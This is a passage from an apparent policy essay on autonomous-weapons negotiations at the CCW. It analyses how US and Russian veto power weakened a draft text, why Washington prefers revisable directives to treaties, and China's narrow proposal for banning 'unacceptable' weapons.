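Russia got much the same result as the United States without being a leader in AI. It has used drones in Ukraine for years, but it has far less computing capacity than the United States or China. If Russia could block rules without a lead, the United States probably didn't need one either. The simplest explanation is that the CCW works by consensus, so any member can block a proposal.

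That explanation is incomplete, though, because a veto gives some states more leverage than others. Suppose a strong treaty that included everyone would be worth 10 to the states that want one, and the same treaty without the United States and Russia would be worth 4. Those states should stay in the CCW and accept a weaker text as long as it is worth more than 4, so the two powers can weaken the text a great deal before anyone leaves. If only Panama objected, a treaty without it might be worth 9.9, so the others could threaten to negotiate elsewhere after its first demand.

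In this example, the more important a state's weapons are, the more it can get for not using its veto. The East Asia Institute, a South Korean think tank, offers a similar explanation in 凤凰网's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026). It attributes the joint effort partly to both states being nuclear powers and permanent members of the Security Council, and also to the Trump administration's scepticism about international oversight of AI and Russia's distrust of Western-led rules.

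None of this requires a technological lead. A state with a large army and many drones is important to a treaty even if its software is a year behind. A lead may still have helped the United States in less visible ways. For instance, its lawyers may have better understood how the weapons work, or other governments may have been more eager to have it in the agreement, though the Russian delegation seems not to have needed these advantages.

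A better test would come in a forum where Washington has no veto. Supporters of a treaty could take the issue to the General Assembly, as supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty did, or organise their own talks, as campaigners against landmines did. If the United States still got much of what it wanted there, its influence would have to come from something other than its veto. So far the majority has stayed in the CCW, presumably because it thinks a treaty without the main military powers would achieve little.

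### Why Washington prefers non-binding rules

In Geneva, American officials resisted a treaty mostly by arguing that the laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons. Those laws require armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, whether a person or a machine picks the target. This is correct, and other governments agree. But the laws of war don't specify how much testing a targeting program needs, or how long a drone may search before its commander's decision is out of date. The Pentagon wrote its directive because it thought its own forces needed guidance on such questions, and other armies presumably need it too.

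Another reason is sovereignty. The Trump administration voted against a UN resolution on military AI, saying it risked leading to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology and American forces. Just Security reports that the administration also expected UN decisions about AI to stifle innovation, and contrasts this with active US participation in the first two REAIM summits. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, so the objection makes more sense as a concern about where they might lead.

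A better argument for using directives instead of treaties is that they are quicker to change. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that an AI policy could be out of date six months after officials wrote it. The Pentagon can revise a directive every year, as Trump ordered, while amending a treaty takes years and needs the other parties' agreement. The history of early limits on aerial bombing gives this argument some support. But a treaty can avoid the problem by setting a general rule, as the ban on blinding lasers does.

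These arguments are reasons to refuse a treaty, but they explain less well why the United States weakened the September text, which was not legally binding and was close to what American officials said they preferred. It probably did so because everyone saw the text as a draft for a treaty, and a government that expects to be bound later has to fight over the wording now. Non-binding rules are therefore less useful as a compromise than they seem, since a state that fears a treaty may resist even a voluntary text that could lead to one.

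### China's position

China has long told the CCW that it favours a binding agreement, but on terms that would limit very little. In a 2022 paper, Chinese diplomats proposed banning only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, meaning those that are lethal, operate without any human intervention, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that take them beyond what people expected. Few armies would want a weapon with all five features. China would regulate other autonomous weapons, so it could support the ban and continue building armed drones.

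Beijing's refusal to endorse the 2026 summit declaration fits this caution. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports the views of a Chinese analyst named Jin, who argues that principles such as "responsible use" are too vague. Jin also thinks the declaration did nothing to balance the advantages of states that developed the technology early, and that China feared it would entrench Western dominance. This isn't an official statement, but it describes a problem for any leading state that wants to write the rules. A rival can more easily see American principles as a way to preserve the United States' lead when that lead seems large.

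Dodge and Hochberg suspect the reverse, that Beijing would use arms control on AI to cheat. The concern is reasonable for limits that nobody can verify, and an open society with private companies and a critical press would find it harder to cheat in secret. But it is much weaker for promises that each side has its own reasons to keep. China gains little by secretly handing its nuclear decisions to software, and if it did so anyway, refusing to discuss the subject would not have made the United States any safer.

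American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and the two governments returned to the subject around Xi's visit in September 2026. Experts from the two countries have also agreed on joint proposals, published through Brookings. The more promising subjects are probably those where each side would gain even if the other did only part of what it promised. For example, if an autonomous ship or drone malfunctioned near the other side's forces, a quick message that nobody had ordered an attack could stop a clash. Neither government would have to reveal its code, and it would not matter much which had the better AI.
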